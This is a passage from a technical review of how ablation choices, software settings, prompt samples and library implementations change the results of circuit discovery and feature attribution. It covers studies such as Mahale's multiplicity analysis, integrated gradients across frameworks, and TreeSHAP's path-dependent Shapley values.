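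These definitions haven't replaced the others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for instance, uses "faithfulness" for the KL divergence at the last token, where lower is better. A reader who sees only "faithfulness: 0.1" can't tell whether the score is good or bad.

### The known circuit that three methods missed

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) includes two tiny transformers to provide known circuits for comparison. Both were built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a network's weights. One program reverses a list. The other computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x", so the input a, x, b, x gives 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5.

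Conmy and colleagues tried three automatic methods for finding circuits. Their own method, ACDC, works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose ablation makes little difference. Of the other two, one learns which parts to keep and the other estimates each part's importance from gradients. ACDC did poorly on both programs when it replaced activations with those from other inputs, but perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Conmy and colleagues reported both results and concluded that the methods are sensitive to such settings.

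Miller and colleagues traced the failure on the "x" program to a single edge, which runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer. The head uses this edge only to get each token's position. The third token is third in every input, so replacing the edge's value with one from another input preserves the position information and changes nothing. Replacing it with zeros erases the position and breaks the program, so the edge is necessary under zero ablation but not under resampling. Conmy and colleagues' answer key included the edge, but all three methods used or approximated resampling, so leaving it out was reasonable.

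Miller and colleagues rewrote two of the three methods to rank edges instead of nodes, because a ranking of nodes can't exclude an unimportant edge between two important nodes. With these versions, changing the answer key to the edges that matter under resampling was enough to make all three methods recover both programs' circuits perfectly.

Both keys describe the program correctly, but they differ on whether working out a token's position is part of the task. This is also why it is risky to score an automatic method by its overlap with a circuit found by hand, since the method may score lower for using a different ablation.

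The same thing happens in trained models. Mueller and colleagues evaluate every circuit with values from fixed counterfactual prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one fast method of ranking edges got a circuit-model distance (0 is best) of 0.03 when it also used counterfactual values and 0.29 when it used means. Random rankings got 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected the counterfactual version to do better, since it is closer to the evaluation. On a model they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit, the version with means was slightly better at identifying the true edges, scoring 0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect. That is a small gap on one model, but it suggests that the version with the better faithfulness score isn't necessarily better at finding the mechanism.

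### Are some tests better than others?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define what a circuit is supposed to explain. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name should use zero ablation, while one who only wants to know how the model chooses between names should use mean ablation. They therefore argue that a set of prompts has no well-defined best circuit until researchers specify the test. They make an exception for choices that the circuit's definition already settles. If a circuit is specified as edges, the test should ablate edges, and if it specifies token positions, the test should distinguish between them.

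Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, argue that some tests are worse than others. They compared two ways of corrupting the key words in the corrupt-and-restore procedure behind causal tracing: adding random noise to their embeddings, as Meng and colleagues did, and swapping them for similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle-layer MLPs two to five times as high as swapping did.

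Meng and colleagues also restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. They don't call the original result an illusion. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak.

Zhang and Nanda argue against noise because of its effects inside the model. On normal IOI prompts, the name mover heads place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping the names preserves this pattern but reverses the names' roles. Noise splits the heads' attention between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that normally steer the name movers, the logit difference recovered fully after a swap but only about halfway after noise. The noise had evidently damaged more than the information they meant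 to remove.

Zhang and Nanda also object to probability as a metric on mathematical grounds. After a swap, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, in this case below −0.027. One of the two negative name movers scored −0.022, so it was missed. With logit difference, which has no such floor, they detected both heads. Logit difference also cancels out the effect of any component that raises all names equally. However, Tigges and colleagues note that it suits tasks with one right and one wrong answer. For tasks with many acceptable answers, such as completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", they used probabilities.

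These are good reasons to avoid noise and raw probability where alternatives exist. But they don't settle whether to use zero or mean ablation when a researcher hasn't said whether producing a name at all is part of the task. Zhang and Nanda also recommend varying which words to corrupt. Most of their tests missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every test found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead. They suggest that each choice of words traces different information through the model, which is close to Miller and colleagues' position.

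Researchers also disagree about which replacement value is best. Mueller and colleagues favour values from counterfactual prompts, partly because a component then takes only values it could really produce. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation. In the paper's early experiments, activation patching made good scores much easier to reach, but the resulting circuits looked unsatisfying, and mean ablation gave more complete ones.

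Geng and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that realistic values are not enough. They made many altered versions of known circuits, all the same size, and compared them in pairs. They checked whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score in each pair also gave the model's answers more often on new prompts. For IOI, the circuit with the better score did worse on new prompts in 6.1% of pairs under resampling, 24.7% under mean ablation and 19.5% under zero ablation. For a task about comparing years, the figures were 4.4%, 6.2% and 53.4%.

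The comparison is somewhat unfair to mean and zero ablation, because Geng and colleagues always used resampling to judge which circuit was better. Resampling results were therefore checked only against other resampling results, from new prompts and a different metric. Even so, among circuits that automatic methods had found in language models, resampling ranked the worse circuit higher in 16% to 18% of pairs, depending on the metric.

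To find out why, they took 100 of these wrong rankings and restored some of the full model's normal signals outside the circuits. This reversed 96 of the rankings, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. An activation can be natural in the prompt it came from and still disrupt a circuit processing another prompt. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a better test, because the restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute itself.

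### Running several tests on one circuit

Some findings barely depend on which values replace the ablated activations. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating a set of attention heads made the models return completely to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each prompt. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used four replacement values to test a new method for finding the IOI circuit's backup heads. The method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 out of 1. The simpler method of ablating one head at a time ranged from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means, so a comparison that used only zeros would have exaggerated the new method's advantage.

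Checks like these are becoming more common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation, on the grounds that zero is an arbitrary value for a component. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares removal with patching in two directions on the same sets of heads. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores each circuit in six ways because a single faithfulness metric can reverse the ranking of methods.

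Several tests can agree and still be wrong if they share a flaw. Geng and colleagues scored their automatically found language-model circuits with KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, about 8%, all three metrics gave the better score to the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well. All three scores came from the same ablated runs, so changing the metric could not remove the ablation's effect on the circuit. Researchers who want an independent check also need to change the intervention.

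## Do two analysts with the same tool find the same circuit?

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually held the circuit fixed and changed the test. But they increasingly use software to search for circuits, and that software also has settings. Two analysts studying the same behaviour in the same model with the same library can therefore find different circuits if they choose different settings, even before either runs a test.

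In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found that most pairs of settings led to different statements about how GPT-2 small does the IOI task. This result needs careful interpretation because the circuits differ enormously in size.

### How edge attribution patching finds a circuit

Activation patching measures an edge's importance directly, by replacing its value with one from a corrupted prompt. For IOI, that prompt might name a third person where the original repeats "John". As Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) note in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing each one separately takes a lot of compute.

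Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, presented a shortcut called edge attribution patching (EAP). The software runs the model once on the original prompt and once on the corrupted one. It then works backwards from the output to compute gradients, which measure how fast the output metric changes as each activation changes. The score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

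$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the metric falls by 0.1 for each unit the number increases. The score is (5 − 2) × (−0.1) = −0.3, which estimates how much patching the edge would change the metric.

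The analyst then combines the scores from many prompts, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps those above a cut-off, but these steps can be done in different ways. Syed and colleagues describe averaging the absolute scores, while Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, average the scores first and then take the absolute value. An edge that scores +1 on one prompt and −1 on another gets 1 with the first method and 0 with the second. Syed and colleagues keep the top-ranked edges, whereas Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search, because it produced more faithful circuits, and then remove any component that has no incoming or no outgoing connection.

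The scores are rough because they rely on a linear approximation of the metric. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the estimates and the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). If the metric is flat near the original value and drops further away, EAP gives an important edge a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. This also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the metric. Plain EAP can't, because KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so every gradient at that point is zero and every score is too.

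### Fifteen thousand settings for one task

Mahale's question comes from regulation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their general logic. If a provider bases that documentation on a circuit, a second analyst with the same model and tool ought to reach a compatible account.

To see whether that would happen, Mahale varied seven kinds of choice, using only options from published implementations, and combined them in a grid of 18,480 settings. Mahale registered the analysis plan and the pass marks before the main run. One way of scoring edges crashed every time, which left 15,840 settings. In 8,279 of those, no circuit satisfied the threshold rule. The other 7,561 produced a circuit.

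A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement. The main version of the statement records whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers and whether its size class is sparse, moderate or distributed.

The flip rate is the share of pairs of settings that give different statements. If three settings give "early" and two give "late", there are ten pairs, and six of them disagree, so the flip rate is 60%. With $N$ settings, of which $n_c$ give statement $c$, the formula is

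$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Mahale compares circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If one circuit has edges a, b, c and d and another has c, d, e and f, they share two of six edges, an overlap of 33%.

Across the 7,561 settings, the flip rate was 73.2%. With nine different statements, the highest possible rate was about 89%. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. The most common statement came from 41.1% of the settings, about half the 80% that Mahale's most lenient standard requires before a provider can file it.

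The table shows the flip rate that remains when both settings in a pair use the same option for one of the choices.

| Choice | Options | Flip rate with this choice fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 7, of which 1 crashed | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

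Agreeing on the metric helps most, but analysts who did so would still disagree more often than not. Agreeing on the seed, which selects the prompts, hardly helps, partly because the other six choices still vary. This doesn't show that a circuit would stay the same with a new sample of prompts.

### How much of the disagreement comes from size?

The two most common statements contradict each other. One, from 41.1% of settings, describes a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the other, from 28.5%, describes a sparse circuit in the late layers.

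However, the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and 60% of them had one of those two sizes. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges must have produced the "early, distributed" statement, because no other distributed class is big enough to hold them. They make up 87% of that class, so the contradiction is mostly between very small circuits and very large ones. The hand-found IOI circuit has 963 edges in the version that Geng and colleagues tested. A circuit of 10,000 edges is nearly a third of the model, so if one analyst reported 10 edges and another reported 10,000, they would probably notice the difference in size before they compared layers.

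Size also explains much of the low overlap. If one circuit has 10 edges and another has 1,000, their overlap can't exceed 1%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. From Mahale's counts, about 47% of all pairs differ in size by a factor of at least 25, which caps their overlap at 4%. The median overlap of 4% is therefore close to what the mixture of sizes alone would produce. Mahale warns that size distorted three of the study's pooled figures, but does not list the overlap among them.

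Mahale did control for size in the flip rate. When the statement mentions only the layers and both circuits in a pair have the same number of edges, the rate falls to 27.1%, which is still above the 20% that Mahale had preregistered as the threshold for instability. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 38.2%, so the discovered circuits carry information about the model.

The 27.1% disagreement rate is an average, and the rate varies widely with circuit size. When the statement includes the size class again, the average is almost the same, but the rate ranges from zero for circuits of 5,000 edges or more to 58% for circuits of 100. At 1,000 edges, close to the size of the hand-found circuit, it is 51%. The largest circuits agree perfectly because they include so much of the model that the statement can hardly vary. They would easily pass Mahale's 80% standard, but a regulator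 would learn almost nothing from them.

The flip rate depends partly on the program that writes the statements. When Mahale halved and doubled the boundaries between size classes, among other changes, the overall rate stayed between 70% and 77%. Dropping size from the statements, without matching the circuits' sizes, lowered it to 57.3%. A bigger limitation is that the statements describe only where a circuit mostly lies, while researchers usually want to know what particular heads do. Two circuits could contain the same name mover heads but get different layer labels, or get the same label but share no edges. A different set of statements could have produced a much higher or lower flip rate.

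### Is every published setting a defensible one?

Mahale treats an option as defensible if it comes from a published implementation, but a published option may not work. One of the seven documented discovery objectives in the library that Miller and colleagues released failed in all 220 of its runs because the code tried to compute a squared error against an integer target. Mahale left the bug in place because the study was testing the library. A working analyst would have fixed it or chosen another objective.

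Options that are sensible separately can also work poorly together, as plain EAP and KL divergence do. A grid of every combination will include some that no specialist would defend. It may also leave out good ones, such as those that use Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which the library doesn't offer. Additional settings could agree with the most common statement and lower the flip rate, so the measured rate is not necessarily a lower bound for the field, contrary to Mahale's conclusion.

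The discarded settings raise a related problem. Overall, 52.3% of settings yielded no circuit, but the losses fell very unevenly across the four metrics.

| Metric | Settings kept, out of 3,960 | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 877 | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness measures how much damage it does to remove the circuit, and sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone. Removing ten edges may break a behaviour that those edges can't perform by themselves, so a circuit can pass on comprehensiveness without being able to do the task. Comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the surviving circuits and 77% of the pairs behind the 59.4% figure, so we can infer little from that figure about what would happen if everyone agreed to use logit difference.

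A panel of specialists could exclude the settings that none of them would use and repeat the calculation on the rest. The flip rate might well fall, but the 51% at 1,000 edges suggests that it would not fall to zero. Evidence from other models would also help, because the study covers one model and one task. Mahale had registered a smaller grid on Pythia-160m but had not yet run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

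### Changing the prompts

Analysts who agree on every setting can still find different circuits if they use different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement and completing a range of years. For each combination of model and task, they built 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others dropped out.

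Redrawing the same prompts produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.561. Two 100-edge circuits with that overlap would share 72 edges. The average was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Oddly, redrawing the same prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did, though the averages may not be fully comparable because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn datasets.

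The instability comes partly from the model and partly from the approximation. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average size. With EAP's estimates, the variation was often larger than the average. Edges are then kept or dropped by rank, so a small difference in score can decide whether an edge is included.

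They also varied the settings while keeping the data fixed. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the year task, six of seven configurations produced circuits that disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts. Yet two of these circuits, with 10 and 28 edges, shared only three edges. This is good evidence that circuits with different edges can score equally well. The IOI results are less useful, because those circuits had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

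Wu and colleagues reduced the instability by correcting the scoring rule. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step and sums the products, whereas EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change. Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first step, where the gradient is 1, and rises to 4 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives 4 × 0.5 = 2, even though the activation changed only in the step where it had no effect. CEAP gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, with similar faithfulness.

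A better formula can't remove all the variation, because models handle some prompts differently. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of subject-verb templates whose circuits barely overlapped. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and finds that the circuits cluster by the order of the names. When the answer is the second name in the sentence, GPT-2 marks it as the second item in a pair, and one of the main heads for the task relies on different incoming signals for the two orders. Wang and colleagues used both orders in their dataset, so an average over it mixes the two. An analyst who reports a circuit for "the IOI task" therefore needs to say which templates produced it.

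### When different circuits do the same job

Disagreement about which edges belong in a circuit may not matter much if the different circuits perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes the best case for this. It uses a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C, and has to produce D. The researchers used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times in each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

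The circuits looked different. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three runs on the same frequency band. To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges shared by all five conditions and added edges found in only one. The added edges were useful for the task in general. In Pythia-410m, they raised accuracy by 45.0 percentage points on the words they came from and by 43.4 points on the others. The same number of random edges added 2.4 points.

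To check that their method could detect a real difference, the team also trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the method found that the rules used different circuits. Their conclusion is convincing for this copying task, but it concerns changes in word frequency and repeated runs of one method, whereas Mahale changed nearly every setting.

Mahale anticipated the objection and tested whether the IOI circuits were interchangeable. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits do not behave as copies of one mechanism.

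One weakness of this reply is that the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of examples. If "right" means preferring the correct name to the other one, they were performing at about chance, and there is no reason to expect two such circuits to agree. The result shows that many of the circuits don't perform the task, which is a different problem from performing it in different ways.

Kappa can also be low for circuits that work well. The copying circuits in the four larger Pythia models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. They were right 88% to 96% of the time, and circuits with that accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples. Their kappa could therefore be close to zero too, although *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* presents their agreement as further evidence that they are equivalent. The experiment with added edges is much more informative, and running it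 on Mahale's better-performing circuits would be a fairer test of whether they share a mechanism.

The exact edges matter less for some purposes. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits made of sparse autoencoder features to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Circuits built from two different samples of examples had an edge overlap of 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on another. The steering vectors were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90, because each vector averages over many features. Someone who only wants to steer the model can probably tolerate unstable edges, but someone telling a regulator which connections produce a decision can't.

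### Would a shared benchmark or toolkit help?

If analysts disagree because they choose different settings, one remedy is to fix some of those settings in advance. To compare discovery methods, Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark fixes the tasks, the metric and the counterfactual prompt for each example, and scores submissions on a private test set. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so a method can't succeed by fitting particular words. MIB also tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single threshold.

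This makes rankings of methods much easier to reproduce, but it doesn't establish which circuit is right. Two methods could get the same score with circuits that share few edges. The scores also depend on faithfulness, and Geng and colleagues showed that faithfulness can favour the worse of two circuits.

MIB combines results across circuit sizes by integrating over the proportion of edges, so circuits with up to 1% of the edges receive only about 1% of the weight. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges, because larger ones are hard to interpret. A method could therefore do well on MIB mainly through large circuits that are hard to interpret.

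A common toolkit is a looser kind of standard. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, which offers 13 discovery algorithms through one interface, so an analyst can switch algorithms by changing one word. It saves each circuit in a file that also records the model, task, algorithm and discovery settings, so a second analyst can see how the first one found the circuit.

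Analysts who use different algorithms can find very different circuits. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG recovered 60% of 15 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. CD-T recovered none of them and chose mostly MLPs, although its circuit also scored well on faithfulness. With everything outside the circuit patched, ACDC's circuit scored 0.21 and EAP-IG's scored 1.00.

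*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports the opposite ranking on its copying task. At equal circuit sizes in the models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's recovered 2% to 15%. The two comparisons use different tasks and models, and each sets circuit size in a way that favours the method that performed better. CircuitKIT forces ACDC's result into a fixed number of components, which Seth and colleagues blame for ACDC's low score, while *Many Circuits* makes EAP-IG match the size of ACDC's circuit.

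With EAP-IG, CircuitKIT's recommended default, circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92 across six models and two tasks. This is higher than the 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found, but it measures overlap in components instead of edges, and the circuits are very large. In Llama-3.2-1B, the standard setting keeps 371 of 528 components. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.54, so the 0.83 measured on IOI is better than chance by only about 0.29.

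If everyone adopts the same defaults, their circuits will agree more often whether or not the defaults are good. Similarly, several groups saw the same collapse with ROME because they were all running the same faulty code. Circuit research already depends on a few libraries. Mahale and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* both used Miller and colleagues' library, and Méloux and colleagues used the EAP-IG library with its default settings. Shared defaults can also leave the rest of a library untested. The objective that crashed in Mahale's grid fails on IOI, the most familiar task in the field, but an analyst who never selected it would not see the failure.

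## Do software libraries agree on what an attribution method computes?

Feature attribution should be easier to reproduce than circuit finding, where the software involves many choices that no formula settles and analysts understandably get different circuits. Several popular attribution methods have exact formulas and ready-made implementations, and two libraries that run the same method on the same model often return the same numbers. But results can differ even when every program does what its developers intended, as happens with integrated gradients and Shapley values, two of the most widely used methods.

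### Integrated gradients on a single number

Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way. Feature $i$ receives the share

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input, $b$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The circuit-finding method EAP-IG uses the same idea.

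Take the function $f(x) = x^2$, whose gradient is $2x$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The integral of $2\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is exactly 1. For a neural network, software usually has to approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at a few points, and there are several reasonable ways to place them. With four steps, the results are:

| Rule | Points | Gradients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
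| Left end of each step | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Right end of each step | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.25 |
| Middle of each step | 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75 | 1 |

None of these programs has a bug, and their results get closer as the number of steps increases. With 50 steps, the left rule gives 0.98 and the right rule gives 1.02. The midpoint rule is exact here only because the gradient is linear.

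Using more steps can't remove the effect of changing the baseline. If the baseline is 0.5, the exact answer is 0.75, because $f$ rises from 0.25 to 1. The left rule gave the same number for a baseline of 0. A reader who sees only "0.75" can't tell whether it is a poor approximation for a baseline of 0 or the exact answer for a baseline of 0.5. Rerunning the program with more steps would show which it is, since the poor approximation would move towards 1 and the exact answer wouldn't change.

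When a model has several features, the choice of baseline can also change which one contributes most. Suppose a lender calculates a score by doubling an applicant's income and adding their savings, and an applicant has an income of 3 and savings of 5. Income contributes 6 and savings 5 if the baseline is zero, but income contributes 2 and savings 4 if the baseline is an average applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 1.

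*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes the choice of baseline as a challenge that ideally calls for knowledge of the subject. Zero may not be neutral, and it may lie outside anything in the data. A related method, expected gradients, averages over many baselines instead of relying on one. For $x^2$ at $x = 1$, with baselines of 0 and 0.5, it would give 0.875. A simpler method, Gradient×Input, multiplies the gradient at the input by the input, which gives 2. On a linear model with a baseline of zero, Gradient×Input and integrated gradients give identical answers, so someone who compared them only there could easily mistake them for the same method.

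### Same settings, different heat maps

In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) compared five attribution methods that more than one software framework offers. They applied the methods to a neural network they had trained to detect right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). When the parameters matched, four of the methods gave identical explanations across frameworks, but integrated gradients did not.

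Peter and colleagues ran integrated gradients in TSInterpret, which uses the Captum library, and in SIGN-XAI-2, which builds on the Zennit library. Both runs used a baseline of zero and 50 steps. Across 443 test recordings, the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. No recording had a correlation as high as 0.5. When they took the top 5% of points from each tool, only 26% of the points in either list were in both.

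Peter and colleagues do not identify a cause. The placement of the steps is unlikely to be the cause. With 50 steps, the left and right rules differ by only a fiftieth of the gap between the gradients at the two ends of the path, multiplied by the feature's distance from the baseline. That difference would not normally change a ranking much. Different preprocessing is also less likely, because the other four methods matched.

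Two random selections of 5% of the points would have an overlap of about 2.6%, so the tools' top selections overlapped ten times as much as chance would predict, even though their overall rankings were slightly negatively correlated. This could happen if one tool dropped the signs of the scores. If it returned only the size of each score, and positive and negative scores were equally common and equally large, the rank correlation would be about 0 and the top-5% overlap about 33%. Leaving out the factor $x_i - b_i$ might have a similar effect, because an ECG swings above and below zero. These are guesses, but they are easy to check, because exact attributions must add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, and the output of a program that dropped the signs or the factor usually would not.

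It is also unclear which tool was right. Only the Zennit-based version highlighted the M-shaped wave that cardiologists look for, but the network may not have relied on that wave. The paper's test set of 443 recordings also doesn't match its 80/10/10 split of 3,316 recordings, which would leave about 332 for testing.

The agreement on the other four methods is only partly reassuring, because frameworks often share code. According to Peter and colleagues, tsCaptum wraps Captum, and the evaluation toolkit Quantus takes its attribution methods from Captum, Zennit and a third library. Another framework, XTSC-Bench, takes all its evaluation metrics from Quantus. If two frameworks call the same function, their agreement shows only that both passed it the same arguments.

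Koenen and Wright's innsight is a more independent check because they wrote it for R, whereas the established libraries are all in Python. They validated its output against its Python counterparts. It is not fully independent, though, because it uses the same C++ backend as PyTorch, the deep-learning library on which Captum and Zennit run, so an error there could affect all of them.

Their survey of methods also shows why matching parameters takes care. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Users often set the noise as a fraction of the data's range instead of as a standard deviation. For pixel values from 0 to 255, a setting of 0.1 then means a standard deviation of 25.5, but a program that expects the standard deviation itself would add almost no noise. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through a network layer by layer,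 has several rules for dividing the credit, so two libraries can compute different things under that name. Under the simplest rule, in networks whose only nonlinear step is the ReLU function, it is equivalent to Gradient×Input, so libraries can also compute the same thing under different names.

### What does a decision tree predict when a feature is missing?

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. In feature attribution, a feature's share is the average change in the prediction when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. With two features, $a$ and $b$, the share of $a$ is

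$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{b\})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{a\}) - v(\varnothing)\big]$$

The function $v(S)$ is the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. Everybody agrees on the formula for $\phi$, but a model normally needs all its inputs, so someone has to define $v$ for when some are missing.

The interventional version keeps the known features and fills in the others with values from a background dataset, ignoring any correlation between them. The conditional version averages only over cases that share the known values:

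$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $x_S$ holds the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the unknown ones.

TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for decision trees in the popular Python library SHAP, has a third version, called path-dependent. It walks down the tree from the top. When a branching point asks about a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch that the input would take. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training examples went each way:

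$$v_{\text{path}}(S; T) = \begin{cases} v_{\text{path}}(S; T_x) & \text{if } i \in S \\[4pt] \dfrac{n_L}{n}\, v_{\text{path}}(S; T_L) + \dfrac{n_R}{n}\, v_{\text{path}}(S; T_R) & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

The tree $T$ first splits on feature $i$. Its left and right subtrees are $T_L$ and $T_R$, and $T_x$ is the one the input enters. Of the $n$ training examples, $n_L$ are in the left subtree and $n_R$ are in the right.

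A small example shows how these differ. Suppose a lender gives applicants 50 points for a steady job ($a$) and 50 for savings ($b$). Of 1,000 past applicants, 400 had both, 400 had neither, 100 had only a job and 100 had only savings. Their average score is 50. A new applicant who has both gets 100, so there are 50 points above the average to divide between the two features.

The lender's tree could split on the job first or on savings first, and either tree gives every applicant the same score. Suppose it splits on the job first. If only the job is known, the path-dependent algorithm follows the "job" branch, where 400 of 500 past applicants also had savings, and gets 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. If only savings are known, it follows both job branches with equal weight and gets 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75. The job's share is therefore ½(100 − 75) + ½(90 − 50) = 32.5, which leaves 17.5 for savings.

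| Version | $v(\{a\})$ | $v(\{b\})$ | Share of job | Share of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 75 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| Conditional | 90 | 90 | 25 | 25 |
| Path-dependent, job first | 90 | 75 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Path-dependent, savings first | 75 | 90 | 17.5 | 32.5 |

The path-dependent version treats the feature at the top of the tree as the conditional version does, and the feature below it as the interventional version does. All the versions would agree if the two features were independent. Here they are correlated, so which feature is given as the main reason for the applicant's good score depends on which one the tree splits on first, even though the order of the splits never affects the score.

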